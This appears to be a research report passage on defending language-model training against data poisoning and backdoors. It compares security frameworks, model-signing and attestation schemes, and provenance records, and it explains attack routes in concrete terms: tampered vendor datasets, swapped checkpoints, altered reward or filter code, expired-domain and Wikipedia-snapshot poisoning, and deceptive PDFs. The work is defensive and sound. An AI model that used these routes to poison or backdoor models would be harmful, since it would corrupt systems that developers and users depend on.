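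OWASP publishes a short list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models and a much longer guide, the AI Exchange.

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in the short list, gives ten mitigations. Several concern training, such as tracking where data came from and how it changed, vetting data vendors, keeping versions of datasets, and watching the training loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors) for signs of poisoning. Others, such as giving the model documents to consult as it answers, apply to a finished system. Most are one or two sentences long and include no standard for judging whether a developer has done enough.

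OWASP (2026) updated the list in August and moved data and model poisoning from fourth to fifth. The lower rank is weak evidence that poisoning has become less dangerous. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the ranking gives weight to practitioners' views, and prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. The list helps teams decide what to work on first, but it was not designed as a standard for training.

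OWASP's AI Exchange is far more detailed, especially about post-training. It recommends version control for reward functions and for the datasets used in learning from human feedback, with different people writing, reviewing and deploying changes to them. It also recommends that developers record digests of the approved weights after training and compare them before deployment. It is more specific than NIST's profile about who may change the rewards.

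Some of the other advice fits large language models poorly. OWASP suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are few, but extra clean text made little difference in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. OWASP also suggests splitting the data at random, training several models and ignoring any whose answers differ from the rest. This may be reasonable for a small classifier, but training a frontier model several times would be extremely expensive. For one method of removing backdoors, the guide cites speed results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which is slim evidence for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

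The two OWASP resources also differ on federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without sharing their data. OWASP mentions it in the short list as a way to limit the effect of altered data, but warns in the AI Exchange that it gives attackers more opportunities for poisoning, since some of the participating devices may be malicious.

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. OWASP refers readers to its entries on poisoning training data, publishing poisoned datasets and compromising the supply chain. ATLAS also lists mitigations, such as cleaning training data and restricting access to it. A security team can use the catalogue to check for known attacks it has overlooked. ATLAS is not designed to set requirements for developers, so it fails the checking test. It does give defenders a common set of names for attacks, which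 has been rare in this field.

### Google, the security agencies and ETSI

Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023 as a set of broad principles, such as extending existing security measures to AI, and later added a map of risks and controls. The risks include data poisoning and tampering with a model's code, dependencies or weights. The controls include cleaning training data, restricting access and managing the integrity of data and models. SAIF therefore addresses much of the problem, but one company wrote it, and its controls describe aims without setting a level that an outside assessor could test.

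The US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. They advise organizations to track where their data comes from, verify it with cryptographic hashes, sign approved revisions and restrict access. They also discuss datasets built from lists of web addresses, where the content at an address can change after the list is compiled. Most of this advice is concrete enough to check. But the guidance covers data, so it offers little protection against someone who alters a reward program or swaps a checkpoint. The agencies wrote it mainly for government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure rather than the few companies that train frontier models.

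ETSI, a European standards organization, has the firmest wording, with many provisions stating what developers "shall" do. It published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then developed them into a European standard, EN 304 223. Developers who train on public data must document how they obtained it, where it came from and how they used it. They must also release cryptographic hashes of any model components they share, so recipients can verify them.

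An assessor could check whether both of these exist. The documentation would help investigators find a poisoned page later, but it would not keep the attacker's text out of the model.

### ISO/IEC standards

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, jointly publish standards, and independent auditors can certify that a company meets them, which gives these standards an advantage in adoption. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly, and Microsoft and Google have obtained certificates for some of their AI products.

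An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate reveals little about how a company protects training. OWASP's *General controls* explains that the standard concerns governance and does not cover how to train models, trace data or manage model versions. A company with good policies and assigned responsibilities could pass the audit even if one employee could still edit the preference data unnoticed.

The general security standards ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 are more useful here. OWASP compared ISO/IEC standards with each of its own controls and found that the standards cover access restrictions and monitoring well, provided a company includes its training data and weights among the assets it protects. Their supply-chain controls don't cover data provenance. The ISO/IEC 5259 series deals with data quality but does not mention ways to detect malicious changes, which matters because poisoned text can be accurate,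 well formatted and free of duplicates. OWASP found no ISO/IEC standard for several other defences, including hardware that keeps data and weights hidden during training.

Two ISO/IEC standards may close some of these gaps. OWASP lists ISO/IEC 5181, on data provenance, as an approved work item, which means that ISO and IEC have agreed to develop it but have not published it. ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, was still a draft in 2025.

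### The documents compared

In the table, "not visible" means that developers may follow the guidance but have no certificate or public commitment that would show it.

| Document | Addresses training | Requirements an assessor can check | Covers every entry point | Adopted by several leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues | Yes | Partly; developers choose which tasks apply | Nearly; synthetic data and user feedback only by implication | Not visible |
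| NIST control overlays | Planned | Planned | Unknown | No; unpublished |
| OWASP LLM04 | Partly | No | No; mostly data | Not visible |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Yes | Partly | Nearly | Not visible |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes, as a list of attacks and mitigations | No | Partly | Not visible |
| Google SAIF | Yes | Partly | Partly | Google's own framework |
| *AI Data Security* (CISA, NSA and partners) | Yes, for data | Mostly | No; data only | Not visible |
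| ETSI EN 304 223 | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Not visible |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Hardly | Yes, but for governance | No | Yes |

None of the documents passes all four tests. ISO/IEC 42001 passes the adoption test largely because it requires so little about training. A company can earn the certificate without changing how it handles datasets or checkpoints. NIST's profile and the AI Exchange require much more, but a developer that follows them has no recognized way to prove it.

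### Missing framework or missing adoption?

This result can be read to mean that no framework exists. The documents overlap, use different terms and sometimes give conflicting advice, so two developers who combined them could produce different private frameworks. A customer comparing the two developers would have no shared requirement to hold them to, and the NIST volume that might supply one is still unpublished.

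The other reading is that developers already have enough guidance but have yet to commit to it. Nearly every entry point appears in at least one document, often with a workable defence. Developers don't need a new standard to compare dataset digests, store reward models separately, verify borrowed models and watch the registry for swapped checkpoints. If every leading developer did these things, training injection would be considerably harder for outsiders and low-level insiders.

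The second reading is more convincing for prevention, because most of the basic precautions are ordinary security work that developers can do without the missing NIST volume. It is less convincing for proof. Even if every leading developer adopted SP 800-218A, each could still choose its own tasks and evidence, and trained weights would still be difficult to track.

Developers therefore lack a common framework in a fairly narrow sense. They have plenty of published advice on preventing training injection, but they have not agreed on which measures are mandatory or what evidence would show an outsider that they had taken them. If a government choosing between two companies' models asked each company to show that nobody had replaced a checkpoint during training, one might produce signed digests for every stage and the other a written access policy. Under current guidance, both could say that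 they had followed NIST's recommendations.

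## Can software supply-chain attestation be applied to model training?

Software companies can already show how they made a program by signing a record of what went into and came out of each production step. A customer can then compare those records with the finished file. Applied to language models, this method can expose a swapped checkpoint or a dataset that an intruder edited in storage, but it cannot detect poison that was already in a file when the supplier signed it. Several developers now sign the models they release, but signed records of how those models were trained are still mostly proposals and prototypes.

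### How attestation works for ordinary software

Programmers write source code, and a process called a build turns it into a program. Most users receive only the program. If someone tampers with the build or replaces the program afterwards, even a careful review of the source code will not protect users. Attestation lets them check that their program came from the reviewed code.

Developers often combine three tools for software supply-chain attestation. The in-toto format structures the records, SLSA specifies what the records must contain and how securely a developer must produce them, and Sigstore is a service for signing them.

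An in-toto statement has a subject, which lists one or more files with their digests, and a predicate, which contains a claim about those files. A claim about a build lists the service that ran it, the settings and the inputs. Suppose a build turns file A into file B, and a packaging step turns B into file C. The digest of B appears in the signed statements for both steps, as the build's output and the packaging step's input, so a customer with C can trace the digests back to A. An intruder who replaces B breaks the chain, because no signed statement describes the replacement.

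The current version of SLSA, 1.2, grades builds on three levels:

- Build Level 1: The developer provides a record of how the build happened. The record is easy to forge, so it mainly helps to catch mistakes.
- Build Level 2: A hosted build service generates the record and signs it. This prevents tampering after the build and deters employees who could lose their jobs for evading the controls.
- Build Level 3: The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from any step that its users control. Most attackers would be unable to forge the record.

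Version 1.2 also added four levels for source code. Level 1 requires a version control system, and Level 2 requires a permanent history with signed evidence of who made each change. At Level 3, the system continuously enforces the organization's own rules. At Level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change.

To verify a program, the customer, or a package library acting for the customer, needs to check the signature and know which build service and source code to expect. If they checked only the signature, an attacker could build a malicious copy of the program on a reputable service and pass verification with an accurate record of that build.

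Signing used to require developers to guard a secret key for years. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that expires shortly afterwards. Sigstore records each signature in a public log, which developers can search for signatures that someone else made in their name.

### Attacks that attestation can stop

SLSA addresses kinds of attack that have already happened. In 2020, intruders broke into the build platform of the software company SolarWinds and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour to every build. SLSA's Build Level 3 is meant to make such tampering much harder. In the attack on Codecov, which makes tools for testing code, someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to where customers downloaded the real one. A build record would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build. At SushiSwap,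 a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with access to the source code changed it to redirect money to themselves. A second reviewer could have caught the change.

All three attacks have counterparts in training. An intruder can tamper with the training platform, swap a finished checkpoint or change the code that filters data and calculates rewards.

SLSA does not protect customers from a company that deliberately makes malicious software. It also does not stop two employees who collude, or a reviewer who approves changes without reading them. These gaps matter for secret loyalties because an executive may be able to direct both the person who makes a change and the person who approves it.

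### Training as a build

Google proposed in October 2023 that developers treat training as a build and training data as a dependency, an outside component that the build uses. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google white paper, develops the comparison in more detail.

Software supply-chain attestation applies most directly to the source code used in training. Training scripts, filters and reward functions are ordinary code, so a developer can keep them under version control and require two people to approve changes.

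Training data fits SLSA less well. SLSA defines "source" as something that people directly wrote or reviewed. Nobody has reviewed trillions of tokens of web text, so the data counts as a dependency, as Google proposed. But even Build Level 3 requires only a "best effort" at listing all dependencies. A developer could therefore reach the highest build level without listing every dataset it used, and an unlisted dataset could be the one used in a training injection attack.

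Each training run corresponds to a build. Training a model involves a series of runs, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint, so each run needs its own attestation statement. SLSA grades each build separately, so a fine-tuned model could earn Level 3 even if its base model came with no records.

The finished package is the released checkpoint, with its tokenizer and configuration files. Many developers then shrink the model by storing its weights at lower precision. Chaudhuri and colleagues count this as another build with its own record, because it creates new files that an attacker could alter.

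### Google's prototype and the OpenSSF signature format

Google's 2023 proposal came with a prototype that included model-signing tools and experimental SLSA records for smaller models. Google argued that SLSA needed no special extension for machine learning, although it needed better ways to describe datasets and pretrained models. Developers could train models on existing build services such as GitHub Actions if they did not need specialized chips. Large language models do need them, so they could not be trained this way.

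By April 2024, Google was adopting signed SLSA records for its own models. Each record ties a model to the service account that trained it, so an insider cannot overwrite the weights unnoticed. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledged that the higher SLSA build levels were hard to reach, because training is long, needs a lot of computing power and is difficult to isolate. Google's records of training data did not yet show whether anyone had tampered with the data.

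Chaudhuri and colleagues were also exploring how to reconstruct a model's inputs from Google's data-access logs. A log of every file that a run opened would include files that a team might leave out if asked to declare its inputs. However, it is difficult to match millions of low-level log entries to particular datasets and models.

Signing finished models has advanced further. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that also hosts SLSA and Sigstore, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 and published the signature format two months later. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software computes a digest for every file in a model, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. This prevents an attacker from combining genuine weights with a genuine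 tokenizer from a different version, which would be possible if a developer signed each file separately.

The model-signing format can cover datasets as well as models, but *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) described dataset signatures as a later step. It recommended that developers sign models during training and check the signature every time a model is used, including as the starting point for another model.

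### The Coalition for Secure AI's paper

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose contributors include Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM, approved its signing guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts*, in September 2025. The guidance distinguishes three types of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's digest, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim gives some other fact, such as a test score. In every case, a named party vouches for the claim, and the customer decides whether to trust that party.

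CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible. Signing at the end of training protects the model from then on, including the period before publication when an insider could otherwise swap the checkpoint. A second signature at publication is still useful because it shows that the model went through the developer's release process.

The guidance describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a developer signs the finished model. At the second, signatures link each model to the models and other components it came from. At the third, detailed records of development let a company enforce its policies automatically, for example by rejecting models trained on untrusted data. Most training injection happens before there is a finished model to sign, so defending against it requires the second and third levels.

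CoSAI says that a signature does not guarantee that a model performs well, is fair or withstands attacks. It also claims, less carefully, that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence" when something fails. A developer can sign a model that it trained negligently, and the signature would help prove who was responsible.

### Who signs models today?

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC Catalog, a model hub, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Customers can check the signatures with OpenSSF's software. IBM signs models in its Granite family, but IBM's *Signature verification* page calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing uses.

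Google's security team also tested automatic signing with Kaggle, a Google-owned site where people share models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. This removes nearly all the work for developers. An earlier scheme at Hugging Face, the largest model hub, let developers sign uploads with their own long-term keys, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few did, probably because managing the keys was a burden.

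Signing during the upload is convenient, but a checkpoint that someone swapped the day before would still receive a valid signature, because the signature shows which account supplied the file. The hub also certifies the uploader's identity, so an intruder who controlled the hub might be able to sign in other people's names. The public log would contain evidence of this, but someone would have to check it. CoSAI's claim that model signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious hub altering a model is true only if the developer signs before uploading, with an identity that the hub does not control.

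These examples all come from companies that distribute their weights. A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights, so they cannot compute the digest. The model's developer could still sign its checkpoints internally and show the records to an assessor. An Anthropic employee co-chairs CoSAI's technical steering committee, but this is not evidence that Anthropic signs its own checkpoints.

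### A gate that checks the records

Signed records offer protection only if someone checks them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, a March 2026 paper by Zhuoran Tan, Jeremy Singer and Christos Anagnostopoulos of the University of Glasgow, proposes an automatic gate. A dataset, model or software package would have to pass it before entering a company's training, fine-tuning or deployment systems.

The gate relies on six kinds of claim about training:

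1. Data: the datasets, with their versions or digests, and how the run sampled from them.
2. Code: the training scripts, their configuration and the exact revision.
3. Software environment: the versions of important packages and the digest of the system image.
4. Settings: the learning rate, batch size, random seeds and similar choices, stored as hashes.
5. Hardware: the type of chip and the versions of its drivers, also stored as hashes.
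6. Run record: the start and end times, a checksum of the training logs and the digests of the output files.

The developer records each claim as an in-toto statement, signs it through Sigstore, and ties it to the model's digest. Storing settings as hashes keeps them private and lets an auditor who later receives the settings confirm that they match the hashes.

The list has no separate entry for a base model or a reward model. Training injection can occur through either, so a developer using the scheme against such attacks should record their digests too.

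A second set of claims, covering release, describes the model's identity, its file format, any code included with it, the results of security scans and basic tests, and the permissions it needs to run.

The gate first checks that the file format is safe. It then verifies any signatures and training records, and scans the files for malicious code. A company can also feed in warnings from its own monitoring tools. The gate allows the item, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine, and records the reasons.

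Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos give the example of a team that downloads a checkpoint and tokenizer from a public hub. The files are unsigned, and their format allows code to run when the model loads. The gate quarantines them and lists what is missing, so the team can ask the publisher for a signature or repackage the model in a safer format. If the model tries to contact an outside server when loaded in an isolated test environment, the gate can block it.

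The paper presents a design and an evaluation plan, but no results. The researchers intend to test the gate on a compromised software package, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They plan to measure how much delay the gate adds, how often it stops harmless files, and whether its reports help people decide what to do. They also plan to measure coverage, which they define as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules.

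That coverage score could be misleading for backdoors, because a gate that quarantined every unsigned model would score well on unsigned backdoored models without detecting any backdoors. The test on harmless files would reveal this problem only if many of those files were unsigned too. The researchers accept that static checks cannot reliably find subtle backdoors, and a backdoored model with complete, validly signed records might pass the gate.

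### Following one dataset through fine-tuning

Suppose a company buys 20,000 example conversations about programming from a data vendor, filters them, and uses them to fine-tune a model it downloaded from a hub. The table shows the signed statements, with digests shortened from their usual 64 characters.

| Step | Inputs | Output | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor delivers the dataset | none listed | dataset 3fa9 | vendor |
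| Publisher releases the base model | none listed | base model 51d4 | publisher |
| Company filters the dataset | dataset 3fa9, filter code c806 | filtered dataset b27c | filtering server |
| Company fine-tunes the model | filtered dataset b27c, base model 51d4, training code e81a | checkpoint 90ce | training platform |
| Company releases the model | checkpoint 90ce | manifest a4d3 | release system |

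The company computes the digest of the delivered dataset, gets 3fa9, and confirms that the vendor signed that digest. It checks the base model the same way. An assessor can later trace the digests from the released model back to the vendor and the publisher.

Suppose an intruder gets into the company's storage after the filtering and edits 250 of the conversations so that they teach the model to write insecure code. The digest of the filtered dataset changes from b27c to 66f1. If the training platform checks its inputs, it detects the mismatch and stops before training starts. If it only records them, its statement will list 66f1. An assessor will discover the tampering because no filtering step produced that file, but by then the company will have trained on the poisoned data. CoSAI advises users of a model to verify it just before loading it, which leaves an intruder little time to change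 the files after the check. The same precaution makes sense for datasets.

If one of the vendor's employees instead plants the same 250 conversations before the vendor signs the dataset, the digest 3fa9 belongs to the poisoned file from the start. Every check then passes, and the model learns to write insecure code. A backdoor in the base model would also go unnoticed if it was there before the publisher signed. The chain begins with the first signature, so it does not cover the earlier part of each file's history, which the table marks as "none listed".

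The records would still help with the clean-up. Once someone found the poisoned conversations, the company could search for every checkpoint descended from 3fa9 and withdraw those models. Without the records, it might have to investigate every model it had trained since the purchase.

An insider could also run altered code on the filtering server to let harmful examples through. The server would sign an accurate statement listing the altered code's digest instead of c806. The company would notice only if its rules specified c806 as the approved version.

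### Where training differs from a software build

Developers can make some software builds exactly repeatable, so that the same inputs produce an identical file. Two independent services can then run the same build and compare digests. This is one way to meet SLSA's requirements, but it is optional. Exact repetition is much harder for large models, and a second training run could cost as much as the first. If the training platform signs a false record, outsiders usually can't expose it by training the model again. Trusted hardware or repeating part of the training might provide other evidence.

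Training is also less orderly than a software build. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that it often consists of improvised steps across several systems, with no central record. Some training software lets engineers add data or code during a run. A statement based on the planned configuration would miss those additions, so the platform has to record what the run actually used.

Datasets are also harder to review than code, because people can't read through a change that adds millions of documents. SLSA's threat list includes an attacker who hides something malicious in an image file because the reviewer will see only unreadable binary data. Its remedy is to display the image properly. There is no equivalent for a huge dataset, so requiring two approvals may achieve little when both reviewers see only a name and a digest.

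Datasets also change often. Teams clean, copy and extend them without always giving them a new version number, and a dataset built from live user activity may never have a final version. A developer can solve this by saving and signing a fixed copy for each run, which takes extra storage. The developer must also decide how much detail to record. A dataset's name takes little space to store but does not prove which contents were used in training. A digest for every example would let an investigator check whether a particular document was in the training data, but the records would be far larger. Chaudhuri and colleagues left this choice open, and it affects how far anyone can trace training data to its sources.

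A long training run saves many checkpoints, and an intruder could interrupt the run and make it resume from a corrupted copy. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore prefer signing every checkpoint when the run uses shared machines. But the files are huge and signing them could slow training, so Google's software left this option off by default.

Reaching SLSA Build Level 3 would take new infrastructure. The system that writes the records must be outside the control of whoever starts the run, and it must work with the specialized chips used for training. A draft of the next SLSA version includes a track for detecting tampering with the core components of a build environment. That could help detect attacks on the training platform, but it would not make the data easier to inspect.

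### Keys and the cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

Anyone who obtains a signing key can sign malicious files with valid signatures. CoSAI favours Sigstore's short-lived certificates for this reason and cites SolarWinds as a case of leaked keys. SLSA instead describes that attack as a compromise of the build platform, in which case short-lived certificates would not have helped. Even with these certificates, attackers can target the signer's account, which is how the Miasma worm's packages got valid signatures.

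A signature can also fail if someone breaks the mathematics behind it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

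Some evidence suggests that the weaknesses concern elliptic-curve cryptography. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) says so directly, but it is a brief report from a minor outlet. Better evidence is that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, on March 15, 2027, according to the security newsletter article *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

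This matters for model signing because Sigstore's tools have used ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, with the same P-256 curve by default. If the reports are right, the weakness probably affects many existing signatures on models and training records. Nobody has publicly shown that they can forge one, and the resources needed to do so are unknown.

Two other results from the same weeks are less worrying. Google DeepMind's agents made it cheaper to forge signatures with obsolete 1024-bit RSA keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Anthropic published new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take more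 operations than there are atoms in the universe, so ML-DSA is still a reasonable replacement for elliptic-curve signatures.

Digests would still be useful if attackers could forge signatures. They rely on different mathematics, and none of the public reports describes a weakness in them. A company that keeps its own protected copy of a dataset's digest could detect a change to the file even if the vendor's signature were forged, but a company that relies only on the signature could not.

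Training records need to last longer than most signatures because investigators may want them years after a model's release. A developer can sign new records with a post-quantum scheme and re-sign old ones while it still has good reason to believe they are genuine. If it waits until forgery is practical, it may not be able to tell its own records from an attacker's.

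## Can training data be traced to its sources?

Developers can trace most training data to its sources if they record those sources while collecting it. They can rarely trace it afterwards, because web pages change, vendors revise their files and companies retire the models that generated synthetic examples. Published records usually contain few details. Many models come with no named training dataset, and a name alone does not show which version the developer used.

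### What to record for each kind of data

The chain of signed statements in the previous section began when a vendor delivered a file. Provenance records cover what happened before delivery, and which details are useful depends on the kind of data.

| Kind of data | What to record | What the record cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Address, time of download, digest of the page | Who wrote each part of the page |
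| Purchased data | Supplier, everyone who held or changed the file, digest at each handover | What the supplier's staff did before the first digest |
| Synthetic data | Generating model and its base model, prompt, any source document | Whether the generating model was itself poisoned |
| Human labels | Reviewer, version of the instructions, every revision and who approved it | Whether the reviewer was honest |

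Banerjee and Aarne recommend most of the entries for web and synthetic data, along with a log of every filter and change a developer applies. Purchased data is harder to trace, and they call for more research into how a vendor could prove to a buyer that nobody tampered with a dataset before delivery.

Records of where labels came from need more detail than a dataset's name and date. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that labels depend on the instructions, the group of people who followed them and the rules for settling disagreements. If an intruder uses one account to reverse 200 preferred answers in one night, a digest shows only that the file has changed. If every label has a reviewer code and a revision history, the developer can see that one account made all the changes that night and restore the earlier versions.

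The record also has to track each document through filtering and splitting. Unless every document keeps an identifier throughout, a developer may not know which of the pages it downloaded were used to train the model. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS help by saving fixed snapshots of a dataset that a training run can refer to.

### Formats for provenance records

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the datasets, models, code and packages that went into an AI system. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. SPDX 3 has a dataset profile with fields for the data's size, its known biases, how it was collected and processed, and how others can obtain it. It can also link a model to the datasets used to train it. A model's entry in CycloneDX can link to its datasets and list the models it was derived from. Both formats can include a hash of each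 file.

Both formats also allow vague entries. Most of the fields about data are optional, so a valid file can describe the data only as "web data". Neither format is practical for listing billions of individual web pages, although a bill of materials can include the digest of a separate file that lists them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* uses CycloneDX for claims about a finished model but not for claims about its training data.

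The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is best known for attaching signed editing histories, called manifests, to photos and videos. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts the method to datasets and models. A photo can contain its own manifest, but dataset files have no place to embed one, so the manifest goes in a separate "sidecar" file kept beside the dataset. For a large collection, the manifest lists addresses and digests, and it can refer to other manifests that cover parts of the collection.

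C2PA's format suits synthetic data fairly well, because the manifest for a model's output can identify the model and the prompt. A manifest can also record which base model and dataset a fine-tuned model came from. However, someone can copy a dataset without its sidecar manifest. Another weakness is that one of C2PA's examples uses SHA-1, an old digest algorithm for which researchers have produced different files with the same digest. Developers should use SHA-256, as C2PA does in its other examples.

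The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published its data provenance standards in 2024. They cover who issued a dataset, where the data came from, when and how it was created, and what the licence and any consent allow. The standards are meant to help a company decide whether it may use a dataset, so this information is most useful for purchased data. It doesn't let a buyer verify the dataset's exact contents, so a buyer worried about tampering also needs a cryptographic digest.

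A developer could combine these formats, but records from different companies would still be hard to connect. Cesarano and Monperrus note that bills of materials describe individual items and do not link them into a complete history. SPDX and CycloneDX provide ways to link items, but companies have no agreement on what each company will record, in how much detail, and who may see it.

### How complete are published records?

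*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had a model card, the page that usually describes a model. The cards varied widely in quality.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an OWASP tool to generate CycloneDX bills of materials from the pages of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and only 39% of the files named a dataset. Almost all had something in the description field, but only 211 had a meaningful description instead of placeholder text.

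The tool found no information about training in any of the files. This probably reflects the tool's limits as much as gaps in the models' documentation, since some publishers do describe their training and the tool may not search the right places. The study also measured bills of materials that a program generated from public pages, not ones that developers wrote. Its results are good evidence that a downstream user cannot get a usable record automatically, but weaker evidence about what the developers know.

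Even a named dataset may be impossible to find. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected 12,514 dataset names from Hugging Face models and could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the site. Many names lacked the part that identifies the publisher. They could link roughly 40,000 of about 152,000 models to a dataset, either directly or through an ancestor model. Each of the 152,000 had received at least one "like" or was an ancestor of a model that had.

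In a study of licences, Jewitt and colleagues found that when a dataset came with a complete licence and copyright notice, only 28% of the models trained on it kept the notice. Developers who drop a notice that the licence requires them to keep are unlikely to pass on optional details about where the data came from.

Larger developers' public disclosures are not much better. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) compared 41 model releases up to August 2026 against 24 disclosure requirements. Of the 27 releases for which the developer had published the weights but little of the data or code, 23 gave the size of the training data and five adequately explained how the developer acquired it. None of the 27 gave enough information for someone else to reproduce the training data, while all 14 of the more open releases did.

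Newer models are not consistently better documented. Documentation scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in six. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed the model's data sources and the share of data from each, but Meta's later reports gave no equivalent breakdown.

Counts of disclosed datasets can also overstate the transparency of fine-tuned models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) grades each derived model only on the data added in the latest step. A model whose fine-tuning examples are public can therefore get the top grade even if nobody has disclosed its base model's training data.

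All of these studies examine public documents. A company may keep much better internal records, which it would need to investigate an attack on its own training. Gaps in the public documents matter most to companies that build on someone else's model, because they cannot check whether it was trained on a dataset that later turned out to be poisoned.

### Web pages that change after listing

Some datasets, including many collections of captioned images, are lists of web addresses, and developers may download the content years after someone compiled the list. In 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could exploit this delay by buying expired domain names on the list. The researchers called this split-view poisoning because the compiler and the downloader see different content.

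"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten datasets and estimated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. The researchers bought some expired domains, served no images from them, and recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs of such an attack and found none.

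#### What digests fix

Comparing each file with a published digest, as NIST recommends, reveals the swap. Six of the datasets began publishing digests after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, and the team added the check to the most popular download tool. However, three large datasets released after the team first made its findings public came without digests.

Digest checks also reject harmless changes, such as resizing an image. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. Accepting only exact matches would have excluded about 60% of the images still online. Some digests tolerate small changes to an image, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match them.

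A digest does not protect against malicious content that was already present when the digest was computed. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and a malicious edit that is live when an article is captured stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. Anyone who downloads that snapshot will find that its digest is correct. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot, ignoring obstacles such as account bans.

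Delaying snapshots works better for Wikipedia. Holding each one back for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors would catch about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes.

#### Web data in 2025 and 2026

For text, the main risk now comes earlier, when a crawler visits the page. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies all of FineWeb and DCLM, two widely used open datasets, and 97% of the documents available in a third, Dolma 3. Common Crawl stores the pages it collects, which removes the gap between listing and download, so everyone who downloads the same archive gets the same text. But there is no trusted earlier copy of each page to compare with the archive, so a digest of the archive protects whatever the crawler found, including any text that had already been tampered with.

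Some website owners and activists try to feed crawlers bad text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain, a data-poisoning service from December 2025, and two "tarpits", Iocaine and Nepenthes, which trap crawlers in machine-generated pages. In the online discussions the study collected, people in 11 threads said such text gets through developers' filters, while people in 16 expected the filters to remove it. Once a developer knew which sites had served such pages, a provenance record would help it remove them.

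A correct web address can still give the wrong impression of who wrote the text. If a stranger posts a comment under a newspaper article, the record will list the newspaper's address. Graf and colleagues estimate that planted comments could end up in 0.13% of documents. By comparison, all of Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Developers who trust a site because of its reputation should therefore separate the comments from the article, or remove them.

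PDFs create a similar problem inside a single file. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) describes PDFs in which the displayed text differs from the text that software extracts, and finds that many extraction tools and AI services are vulnerable. A person could approve the file and its digest would match, but the model would train on different text. Developers can record a second digest for the extracted text, along with the version of the extraction software. That would not reveal the mismatch by itself, but it would let an investigator recover the text used in training.

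### Synthetic data and subliminal learning

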